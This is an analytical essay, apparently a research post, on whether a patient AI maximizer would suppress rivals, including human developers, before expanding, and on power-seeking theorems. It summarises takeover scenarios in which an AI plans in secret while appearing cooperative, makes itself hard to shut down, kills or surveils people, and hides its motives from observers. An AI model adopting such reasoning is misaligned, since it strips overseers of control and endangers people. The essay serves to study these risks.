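An agent can also put off a task forever even when it has nothing to gain by waiting. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. Their agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that it can do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button.

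The agent makes this mistake because it trusts its own future reasoning too much. It assumes that whatever its later self proves must be true, and its later self assumes the same about the self after that. In formal logic, a system that fully trusts its own proofs in this way is inconsistent. Using a different system at each step doesn't fully solve the problem. Yudkowsky (2013) describes the Procrastination Theorem, which concerns an endless series of logical theories in which each proves that the next is sound. Such theories can be true only of number systems that contain infinitely large "numbers" as well as the ordinary ones. An agent using them could be certain that the button gets pressed at some step, even though it isn't pressed after any finite number of steps.

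Fallenstein and Soares offer a partial solution that uses discounting. An agent can safely trust its successors about claims that would fail at some definite time if false, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time t", for every t. "The button gets pressed eventually" doesn't qualify, because no finite wait can refute it. If the agent discounts the future, rewards after a late enough date have almost no weight, so the agent can restate its claims about total reward in the form it can trust.

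In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter found the problem hard to take seriously, because so many systems of reasoning fail on infinite problems and such situations seem so unlikely.

A patient maximizer in an expanding universe can avoid the paradox without discounting. Suppose pressing the button launches its probes. Each year of waiting now loses about three galaxies, so if the agent gains nothing by waiting, it prefers pressing the button today to pressing it later, even if it can prove that it will press the button eventually.

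Even if waiting makes the agent safer, it should eventually stop, because its chance of keeping control can't rise above 100%. The yearly gain in safety must eventually fall below the yearly loss from delay, which is one part in five billion. If the agent starts with a 10% risk of losing control, it can't rationally wait much more than 500 million years, however slowly the risk falls.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) shows a similar effect in an example with the same rising rewards as Hutter's. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, an agent stops after 30 steps. If each step instead reduced a reward's value by one part in five billion, it would stop after about 70,700 steps. But being short-sighted isn't enough to make an agent stop. An agent here that only ever looks two steps ahead never stops, because it always plans to stop at the next step.

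How much delay an agent would accept to be rid of rivals depends on what it loses by waiting. An agent that needs only a few galaxies loses almost nothing as more distant ones recede, because gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 closest companions together. Its deadline might instead be the death of the stars, trillions of years away.

Ord's figure also depends on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the accelerating expansion. If the acceleration isn't real or doesn't last, there would be no limit to how many galaxies the agent could eventually reach. The main loss from waiting might then come from the slow decay of matter. If dark energy instead grew stronger, it could tear everything apart at a definite date, and the agent would have to hurry. According to Ord, current measurements fit the standard account but can't yet exclude these alternatives.

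### Is it safe to wait?

The waits calculated above assume that suppressing rivals reduces the risk, that the agent can do it with the resources it already has, that no other civilization claims the galaxies first, and that nothing destroys the agent while it waits.

If suppression can remove only part of the risk, the agent waits about as long as it would if suppression could remove all of it. Suppose 1 percentage point of the original 10% is permanent and the other 9 halve every ten years. The patient maximizer would stop waiting after about 249 years, almost exactly as before, because more waiting wouldn't reduce the permanent part.

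The assumption that waiting is safe matters much more. Ord notes that a civilization spread over many planets, stars and galaxies is much better protected against disasters. An agent that stays in one place to deal with its rivals lacks that protection. Each year's chance of disaster therefore adds to the loss from delay, just as a hazard had the same effect as a discount rate in the earlier formula. If the agent has a one in a million chance each year of being destroyed by something it would have escaped by expanding, its expected loss from that danger is 5,000 times its loss from the receding galaxies. In the illustration, the wait would fall from about 250 years to about 128. With a yearly danger of 0.01% it would fall to about 61 years, and with a yearly danger of 1% the patient maximizer would expand immediately.

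## Which would come first, suppressing rivals or gathering resources?

Bostrom argues that an agent with no opponents would need only modest abilities to take over much of the accessible universe. If he is right, other agents are a greater threat to a patient maximizer than a shortage of matter or energy, and it has good reason to suppress them before it expands. But suppressing rivals also takes resources, so it would have to gather some first.

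### What an agent could do without opponents

*Superintelligence 8* describes a wise singleton as internally coordinated, patient, careful and unopposed. Bostrom calls the level of ability it would need the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". He thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence would meet it, as would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. He estimates that the resources within reach could support at least 10^85 computational operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives.

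An agent could start colonizing space with few resources, because each colony can supply the resources for further expansion. Bostrom points out that an agent could gradually colonize a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there, by building and launching one successful self-reproducing probe.

An AI needs far more ability when it has opponents. Bostrom lists "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, such as strategy, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these only if it is substantially better in that area than the rest of civilization combined. A wise singleton could reach the stars with far less ability, so most of the ability an AI would need in a world like ours is for overcoming other agents.

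The low threshold supports the view that opponents are the main obstacle, but only for an AI that is already patient and well coordinated, because Bostrom's definition also assumes there is no recklessness or internal conflict. On his account, humanity already has the required intelligence, but its own divisions and carelessness might hold it back even if nobody opposed it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. If Davis is right, an AI could be far above the threshold for expanding alone and still be too weak to overcome opposition. It would then have a strong motive to suppress its rivals but could not do so early on.

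Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers build an AI that increasingly helps to improve itself. The AI then does most of that work and becomes far more capable. Next, it plans in secret while appearing cooperative. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps first killing people to remove opposition. In this sequence, the AI removes opposition after becoming more capable but before gathering resources on a large scale.

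### Why some growth has to come first

Even an agent that cared only about stopping rivals would begin by gathering resources, because it can't stop projects it doesn't know about or can't influence. It would need computing power to plan, income to pay for its work, and a way to monitor what others are building.

Suppose that suppressing every rival takes 100 units of work and that the agent can do one unit a year. If it starts at once, it needs 100 years. But if its capacity doubles each year it devotes to growth, it should grow for six years and then spend about a year and a half on suppression. It would spend nearly 80% of its time on growth, all for the sake of security.

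That plan works only if rivals don't also grow. If the amount of work doubles every year too, growing first gains the agent nothing. If one rival will finish a powerful AI in three years, the agent can't spend six years preparing. It could do only about four of the 100 units of work by then, so it would have to put them all toward stopping that rival and leave the others for later.

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant expected a self-improving AI to put off most kinds of learning. Each redesign might force it to relearn everything, so at first it would learn only what it needed to improve itself. Learning other skills later could take long enough for a competing project to take off. If so, a rival could emerge before the AI had the skills to stop it.

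### Confronting rivals or outgrowing them

Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* gives a simple model of when a stronger agent would confront a weaker one. Each agent tries to increase its power as fast as it can through self-improvement, trade or conquest, and effort it spends on one is unavailable for the others. The stronger agent attacks when it expects to gain more from the captured resources than from spending the same effort elsewhere.

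Conquest is less attractive if the victim is a major trading partner, if others would punish the attacker, or if the victim can make its resources useless to anyone who seizes them. It is more attractive if the weaker agent would negotiate a surrender, or if it has neglected its defences and can't rebuild them quickly. Hoffman thinks AIs may have more to gain from conquest than people do. Much of what a person can produce depends on that person, while an AI could run copies of itself on captured hardware.

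This basic model leaves out the value of being safe. In the earlier example, a rival with 1% of all resources threatens an agent with 99%. The agent should spend at most 1% of the total on a guaranteed victory if it counts only the resources it would capture, but up to 10.9% if it also counts the danger the rival poses.

Hoffman adds longer-term motives by giving some agents foresight. If a singleton is out of reach, foresight changes nothing. If one is likely to form anyway, an agent with foresight tries to slow other projects, speed up its own or influence whoever is ahead. If forming one requires sacrifices that short-term returns would never justify, no agent without foresight will make them, but a patient maximizer might. Hoffman also warns that suppression can backfire by pushing a rival onto a path that is slower but harder to detect, or by making it rush and neglect safety.

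An agent might avoid a confrontation altogether by outgrowing everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this as a route to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. When all economies grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output never change. If advanced AI lets output create more labour, which creates more output, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought's simplest model is

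Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. In this model, an economy that starts with 60% of world output reaches 99% once it has grown about 200-fold. By then the other 40% has only tripled.

The leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise everyone else could trade with each other and outgrow it. It must also stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious difficulty. Blocking the sale of new technology would reduce the leader's own output, and the technology might spread anyway through spying or hacking. Outgrowing rivals is therefore partly a form of suppression, though much milder than attacking them.

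In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter thought that leaks would become much rarer once only AIs held the sensitive knowledge, and that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else. The commenter assumed that other countries wouldn't attack that nation or impose a very strong embargo. An agent that relies on outgrowing its rivals still has to survive any such attempts to stop it while it grows.

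A lead in growth may also be temporary, because others can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by taking the solar system's resources while still far ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have an overwhelming economic advantage. In this scenario, the leader suppresses its rivals by gathering resources, so neither comes first.

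### How to tell security from ambition

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent is growing for security or for its final goal. A paperclip maximizer might make no paperclips for centuries because it does better by building more factories first. Endless growth also doesn't show that an agent has stopped pursuing security. Bostrom notes that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to collect resources far beyond it, since it could use them to build ever stronger defences. If resources became easy enough to acquire, this might continue indefinitely despite shrinking benefits.

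An agent's behaviour is most informative when safety and growth conflict. For example, a trade might increase the agent's output by 10% and a dangerous rival's by 50%. An agent that wanted only to grow would accept the trade unless it had a better offer, while one that feared the rival would refuse, even though refusing made it poorer. The table lists this and other differences that an observer could look for.

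| Situation | Growth for security | Growth for the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| A trade would help a rival more than the agent | Refuses the trade | Accepts if nothing pays better |
| A strong rival disappears | Spends less on monitoring and defence | Keeps its spending plans |
| A rival could use some poor territory | Claims it early | Leaves it until later |
| Nobody else can reach some rich territory | Leaves it until later | Claims it early |

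A patient maximizer would have both motives, since it wants security for the sake of its goal. If the argument is right, its behaviour would change over time, with the behaviour in the middle column dominating until rivals pose very little danger. An agent that knew people were watching for this pattern could hide it, for example by accepting a few harmless trades.

### People as possible makers of a rival AI

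People matter to this argument mainly because, as Soares pointed out, they could build a second superintelligence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call preventing this urgent, because the AI doesn't control when it might happen. The second superintelligence could destroy the first or force it to share the universe's resources. A young AI might even have to act before it was ready.

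Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of success if it acts now and a 90% chance if it waits a year, but loses everything if a rival appears first. It should wait only if the chance of a rival appearing that year is below one in three. So even an AI that doesn't discount the future could be in a great hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes 100 years.

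Their order of priorities is close to the one in the argument about patient agents. The AI first makes itself hard to shut down and prevents competing projects, including any by its own developers. It tries to become much more powerful only after that. They also expect some technological growth along the way, because the AI needs infrastructure that people can't interfere with. They reach these conclusions without assuming that the AI is a patient maximizer, although they do assume it has open-ended preferences that more resources would always help satisfy.

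An AI could put suppressing rivals first without being hostile to people. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky once proposed building a "Friendly AI" that would take over the world, primarily to keep anyone else's unfriendly AI from getting out of hand. A benevolent AI and a paperclip maximizer could therefore both want to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence, even if they had completely different goals after that.

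An AI might not need to harm people to stop them from building another AI. Building one requires computers and technical knowledge, and most people have no part in it. An AI could watch for that activity and leave the rest of human life alone, which fits Christiano's estimate that guarding against humanity would take a tiny share of an advanced civilization's resources. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* thought developers could hide in a basement and use ordinary computers. If that is right, the monitoring would have to reach much further into private life, but it still wouldn't require killing anyone.

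An AI that did only this would resemble the barely detectable machine singleton that Bostrom describes. He warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, or would tend to micromanage and expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies often do. It might encourage diversity among its inhabitants if that helped it achieve its goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that, instead of permanently removing humanity's ability to build rivals, the AI could become so strong that no future superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. But they say this may be impossible if some attacks always take a lot of resources to defend against. In that case the AI would have to keep preventing new projects, however strong it became.

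If suppressing rivals takes few resources, that protects people from harm the AI would do for security, but not from an AI that wants the matter and energy they live on.

### How expansion creates new rivals

An agent that has removed every rival on Earth may create new ones by founding colonies in space. A distant colony can't wait for instructions, so it must be able to make some decisions for itself. If a colony 50,000 light-years away turned against the agent, the news would take 50,000 years to arrive, and any response would take at least another 50,000 to reach the colony. By then the colony could have a vast territory and descendants.

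The colony's goals might change because of a copying error. *Survival Strategies* (2008) suggests that errors in self-replicating probes could lead to an evolving, growing ecology whose members might return to compete with the single intelligent system that sent them. Even if the error produced nothing clever at first, a probe that devoted slightly less effort to guarding the original goal and slightly more to making copies could leave more descendants than an exact copy would.

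*Burning the cosmic commons* (Hanson, 1998) argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Hanson's model predicts how long they stay in one place, how many "seeds" they launch and how fast those seeds travel. An agent could therefore start with perfectly obedient colonists and later find that the variant that spread fastest held the furthest territory. Rare errors matter more here, because an error that speeds up reproduction can be copied into more and more descendants.

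On Earth, a government can often punish lawbreakers, and the prospect of punishment discourages others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that time and distance make this much harder in space. It uses the term "galactic anarchy" for a future in which everyone sets up their own societies without a common authority. To prevent this, it proposes sending superintelligent surveillance along with the colonists, so that enforcement doesn't depend on help from a distant centre.

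### Can a singleton stay coherent?

Hoffman assumes that a singleton, once established, is overwhelmingly likely to be stable, and that agents with the same goal will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. Palladium rejects both assumptions. It argues that minds and governments are never fully unified, and that an agent trying to become a singleton would lose its coherence and its values.

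Palladium argues, in part, that successfully pursuing a value changes the world in which it made sense. Americans still value liberty, for instance, but in Palladium's view the concept has become ambiguous, partly because of what liberty achieved. An AI that rapidly transformed the world would face a more extreme version of this problem. A goal about paperclips could become unclear if new technology produced objects that might or might not count as paperclips.

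A large agent needs specialized departments, and each acquires its own practical interests even if they all share the same ultimate values. Military and economic agencies, for example, compete for resources. Palladium also argues that some disagreements about strategy can only be settled by building both systems and seeing which works better. The systems would then compete for space and resources.

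Palladium's strongest challenge to the argument about patient agents is its claim that outside threats hold factions together. If so, an agent that eliminates every external rival also eliminates a reason for its own parts to cooperate. A patient maximizer would therefore have to weigh the safety gained by suppressing rivals against the increased danger of internal conflict.

Much of this evidence comes from human institutions, whose members have personal ambitions as well as shared aims. Two copies of a paperclip maximizer have the same goal, which is to maximize the total number of paperclips, regardless of which copy makes them. They might disagree because they have seen different evidence, but each would have reason to share what it knew. The comparison with human bureaucracies is stronger if the AI's departments learn separately for a long time and develop different goals.

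Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent such changes, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. He thinks preserving the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so only the goal has to continue. He also recognizes that an agent may need to translate its goal when its basic concepts change. Wanting to preserve a goal doesn't guarantee a correct translation, so his argument only partly answers Palladium's point about changing values.

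Digital storage helps with errors in the copies themselves. Suppose each stored copy of a goal has a one in a thousand chance of damage each year. A single copy has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the agent keeps 11 copies, compares them every year and restores any that differ from the majority, it loses the goal only if at least six are damaged in the same year. The chance of that within 10 billion years is about 1 in 220,000.

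This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that nobody is deliberately altering the copies. It also assumes that the agent can store its goal separately from the rest of its mind. If the goal is spread throughout what the agent has learned, new learning might change it without damaging any file. The agent could keep an unchanged earlier version of itself to check later versions, but the earlier version might not understand them.

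Palladium also cites mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems to suggest that no consistent system can fully model its own consequences. These results limit what an agent can prove about itself, but they don't show that its goals will change, since a system can be reliable without being able to prove it. *Survival Strategies* makes the more modest point that a single intelligent system must also predict its own behaviour well enough to avoid destroying itself.

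Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he names this claim as one of the weakest parts of his own case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Palladium hasn't shown that a stable singleton is impossible, but its argument doesn't depend on that. If the yearly chance of a breakup stays constant, even at a very low level, a patient agent will eventually lose control.

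### Would security slow expansion?

The danger from drifting colonies could limit how far an agent expands. As an illustration, suppose it founds N equal colonies, each with a chance d of drifting, and that any colony that drifts goes on to take everything. The agent's expected holding, measured in colonies, is

N(1 − d)^N.

This is largest when N is about 1/d. If the chance of drift per colony is one in a million, the agent should stop at about a million colonies, because each further colony would add more risk than it was worth. With that many, it would have only a 37% chance of keeping them all. Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To settle them all, at one colony per galaxy, and keep the total risk at 1%, the agent would need a chance of drift of about one in two trillion per colony.

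The limit disappears if colonies can defend themselves. The agent would then lose only the colony that drifted, and founding more would always increase its expected holdings. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists a strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future, along with a world government and strong multilateral coordination. But a strong defence would also protect the colony that had drifted, so the agent couldn't easily take it back.

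If a single drifting colony could take everything, making copies more reliable is as valuable as finding more territory. At the best number of colonies, halving the chance of drift doubles the agent's expected holding. Taking 1,000 years to make that improvement would lose only about one part in five million of the reachable galaxies. A patient maximizer would therefore accept a long delay for better copying if it was reasonably safe from other disasters while it waited.

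The agent might also expand in a less productive way. Bostrom suggests that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten that stability or make a breakup more destructive. Probes that can found independent civilizations seem to be such a technology. The agent could instead send simple machines to collect matter and bring it back, although transporting the matter would waste some of it. Or it could let colonies develop freely in most respects while a guardian on each probe prevented them from changing their goals or building weapons.

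Security also gives the agent reasons to expand. Distant backups protect it from local disasters, and claiming resources early can keep them from a rival. The agent might therefore set up a few closely supervised colonies long before full-scale settlement. If it could make drift rare enough, security would delay expansion only briefly by cosmic standards but have a lasting influence on where the probes went and how much freedom they had. Otherwise, the agent might leave much of the reachable universe empty.

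## Do theorems about power-seeking support the argument?

The argument so far has used agents with particular goals, such as making paperclips. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with almost any goal would seek power. Their theorems support the idea that a patient agent will usually avoid shutdown, but they don't show that it will suppress its rivals. Most of the theorems describe a world with only one agent.

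### How the main theorem works

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved the results that most later theorems build on. Its model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step choices. The world is in one of a fixed number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count.

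An optimal agent picks the actions that give it the highest discounted total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front turns the remainder into an average reward per future step. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and it doesn't have to be power over anyone.

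In the main example, an agent has three options. It can shut down permanently. It can go left into a room with two states, but it can remain only in the lower one. To collect the upper state's reward more than once, it has to leave that state and come back. Or it can go right into a room with two states and remain in either. Whatever it chooses, it can't return to the start.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each option is best and how much power it gives the agent.

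| Option | Best when γ is near 0 | Best when γ is near 1 | Power when γ is near 0 | Power when γ is near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 33% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Go left | 33% | 29% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Go right | 33% | 47% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent with a discount factor near 0 cares only about the next state. Each option leads to one next state with a random reward, so each is equally likely to be best. A patient agent cares about where it can stay. Shutting down gives it one state and the room on the right a choice of two, so going right is best twice as often as shutting down. The room on the left loses power as the agent becomes more patient, because a high reward in the upper state is available only half the time.

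The effect grows with the number of states available to the agent. If a patient agent could stay forever in any of 999 states besides shutdown, shutting down would be best for only one in 1,000 random reward functions.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards in the left room with those of the matching states on the right makes going right better. The reverse swap doesn't always make going left better, because the right room has an option that the left room lacks. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour going right, meaning that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour going right as going left.

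### Where patience comes in

Exact copies like these two rooms are rare outside toy examples. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that applies more widely, but it requires a discount factor of exactly 1, which means the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up, not what happens along the way. Their example is Pac-Man without its usual score. Dying leads to one permanent "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of other endings possible. For most reward functions, a perfectly patient player therefore avoids dying immediately.

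An action that strictly increases power at a discount factor of 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether such actions are more likely to be optimal at those factors.

This does support a link between patience and survival. But since no finite delay changes a long-run average, we can't use the theorem to work out how long a patient maximizer would spend dealing with its rivals before expanding.

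Gaining power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. In another of their examples, going north keeps three final states within reach, while going north-east leads more directly to two of those three. North gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but north-east is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because the best final state is one of its two in two thirds of cases. Similarly, an agent that could already get what it wanted might have no use for the extra options it would gain by suppressing rivals.

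*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results beyond perfect agents to many other ways of making decisions. In each of these, changing the settings can redirect the agent towards different outcomes, which is also true of many useful methods for training AI. Turner found that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it.

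### A world with no one else in it

All of these theorems assume an environment with fixed rules. A rival could appear only as part of that environment, perhaps as a yearly chance that the agent lands in a state it can never leave. Such a rival couldn't learn, bargain or respond to a threat.

In such a model, the same counting can support suppressing a rival or leaving it alone, depending on what the modeller assumes each choice leads to. Suppose suppression keeps ten final states within reach, and leaving the rival alone always ends in defeat. A patient agent with random rewards then suppresses the rival in 10 of 11 cases. Now suppose suppression keeps five final states within reach, and leaving the rival alone keeps six different ones within reach, because some of them require a partner. The agent then leaves the rival alone in 6 of 11 cases.

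Turner and colleagues write that they "do not yet formally understand" if, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. They conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal agents accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This is very close to the argument about patient maximizers, but they extrapolated it from their theorems without proving it. A proof would have to show that the agent can't get enough resources without taking them from others, and that taking them is worth the resistance it provokes.

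### Adding a second agent

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Stavrianos and Turner extended the definition of power to several players. Each player has a random goal, and its power is how well it could do on average across its possible goals, given how everyone else plays. They studied constant-sum games, in which the players divide a fixed total, so one player can gain only if others lose. The players' powers in these games add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only when everyone is responding as well as possible to everyone else.

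Chess is an example, if we ignore draws. Suppose two beginners play so badly that either could win 90% of the time by playing well while the other played as usual. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, each has a power of 0.9. The sum is 1.8, although only one of them can win. As both improve, they stop giving each other such chances, and the sum falls to 1.

Power therefore becomes scarcer as opponents become more skilled, but the proof assumes total conflict from the start. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that players with identical goals would all have as much power as possible. For the cases in between, the follow-up *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* offers only a hypothesis that scarcity depends on how well the players' goals agree. Those are the cases that matter here, because a paperclip maximizer and an AI that computes digits of pi come into conflict only if they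 want the same resources or have reason to fear each other.

Harris and Suo (2022) tested agents with unrelated goals in a series called *Experiments in instrumental convergence*. Two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other an AI, moved around a grid of nine squares. The human learned first, and the AI then learned its best response to the human's fixed behaviour. This setup was meant to reflect how much faster an AI might learn. Harris and Suo repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's power in all 81 combinations of positions.

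When the goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5. This happened even though the agents could share a square and could not block each other. The conflict disappeared only when the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2, under the method Harris and Suo used to mix related and unrelated goals. They describe such agents as "emergently competitive", at least in the settings they examined.

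The human, though, had more reason to restrict the AI than the AI had to restrict the human. The human had less power when the AI stood in the centre of the grid, where the AI had the most options. The AI's power hardly depended on where the human stood, apparently because it could already exploit the human's behaviour almost perfectly. The experiment shows that unrelated goals can produce conflict, but it doesn't suggest that a dominant AI would gain much from suppressing a weaker agent. It also leaves out the main reason to fear a rival, since the simulated human couldn't learn anything new once the AI had appeared.

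### Why power has no single scale

Tarsney uses a more general definition of power that doesn't involve rewards at each step. An agent's power depends on which probabilities it can give to the possible final outcomes. If one position offers every choice that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to pick the first. If the first expands the choices in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it.

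This may seem too obvious to need proof. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that power is of course useful if it simply means being able to pursue your ends without sacrificing anything. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent would accept at least a small risk to gain choices in every direction.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest at about 8%. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster will choose the first option, while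 an agent that values only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

A general theory of power can't predict every choice of an agent with unknown goals, and the choice between suppressing rivals and gathering resources may be one it can't predict. Suppression makes a disaster less likely, while resources can make a particular success more likely. We can still say something about which a patient maximizer would choose, because we know enough about its goal to see that defeat would prevent nearly everything it aims to achieve.

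Tarsney's results are more predictive when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

This is the singleton case. An agent doesn't have absolute power if a rival wants something different and can block some of the outcomes the agent might choose. To get that power, the agent would have to defeat such rivals, change their goals or make them unable to interfere. But a singleton could be safe from everyone and still lack absolute power, because it might be unable to do many of the things it wanted.

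An agent that would like absolute power might still decide not to try for it. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. If it expects 0.9 from living peacefully among others, it should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it expects 0.1, any chance above 10% is enough. Tarsney thinks his results may have relatively little bearing on AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for absolute power and trying to get more power is often risky.

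Tarsney's proofs do not depend on the agent being patient. An agent that cared only about next year would also prefer absolute power, though it would have less reason to sacrifice next year's results to secure control of the distant future.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. He also distinguishes pursuing power from pursuing enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. For example, most people want to earn money, but very few want to rule the world. Evidence that agents tend to seek some power is therefore weak evidence that they would seek total control.

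He argues that the results of Turner and colleagues mostly show that agents avoid shutdown, which matters once an AI is already trying to take power from people, but not that it would try. This objection is less damaging to the argument about rivals. A victorious rival could shut the agent down, so wanting to avoid shutdown is itself a motive to suppress rivals. But the theorems don't show why the agent would choose suppression over strong defences or a deal.

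Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent's behaviour by counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three other places to stay, a patient agent with random rewards enters Dreamland 97% of the time. If real agents behaved like that, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they would instead see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, then the number of states outside shutdown is also a poor guide to their behaviour.

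The best reply appeals to the agent's actual goal. A paperclip maximizer would make no paperclips in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains, so it stays out. It avoids permanent shutdown for the same reason. This reply supports the conclusion for that agent, but it relies on the informal argument about open-ended goals instead of the theorem.

Thorstad also objects to rearranging the reward functions. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Training might likewise make some goals far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner later added a warning to his work with Stavrianos that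 it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because rewards shape an AI during training and don't simply become its goals. If so, we can't use a theorem about most reward functions to work out how often training would produce a patient maximizer. The theorem may still help predict what such an agent would do if someone built one.

An agent could also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so the overall tendency towards power may survive. But developers who fear a takeover have good reason to train for the aversion, and then it would no longer be true that we know nothing about the agent's goals.

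According to Thorstad, Gallow similarly finds that agents may have some bias towards keeping their options open, but that we can't show they will seek power in any troubling way without assuming more about what they want. This bias makes some choices more likely without guaranteeing them. It is also different from a bias towards making those options as secure as possible. And disempowering people could close off options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

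A rival that could permanently defeat the agent might threaten far more options than it provides, and a patient agent would care about that loss however far into the future it lasted. This is a good answer to Gallow if the rival is that dangerous, but it doesn't apply if the rival is harmless or if the agent could make it harmless and keep trading with it.

### What remains of the case for suppression

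The table separates the claims by the kind of support they have.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A patient agent usually avoids permanent shutdown if it has many other possible endings | Theorem about one optimal agent in a fixed environment |
| Power becomes scarcer as opponents play better | Theorem about games in which one player can gain only if others lose |
| Agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict | Experiments on a small grid |
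| Patient agents accumulate resources at the expense of others | Conjecture |
| Suppression protects an agent better than defences or a deal would | Informal argument |

The theorems establish only part of a motive for suppressing rivals. If a rival could permanently end a patient agent's pursuit of its goal, most goals would give the agent some reason to prevent that. None of the theorems shows that a rival is that dangerous, that suppressing it would work, or that the agent has no easier way to protect itself.

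A proof that patient agents suppress rivals would need a model in which the rival can learn and respond, and the agent can choose between suppression, defence and agreement, each with realistic resource requirements and risks. Even then, the result could change with those requirements and risks. Suppression may be an easy choice if policing a rival takes a trillionth of the agent's resources, but a patient agent would risk a great deal by starting a war that it has a 20% chance of losing.

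## Does patience favour fighting rivals or living with them?

Game theorists have results showing that patience can favour either peace or war. Patient players can keep the peace because each has a long future to lose in a feud, but they can also have a reason to fight because the winner enjoys the prize for so long. Which result applies depends mostly on whether a defeated player can ever come back.

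### Why patient players can cooperate

The folk theorem applies to games that the same players repeat with no known end. If the players are patient enough and can see what the others did, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it. They do this by threatening later punishment for anyone who deviates.

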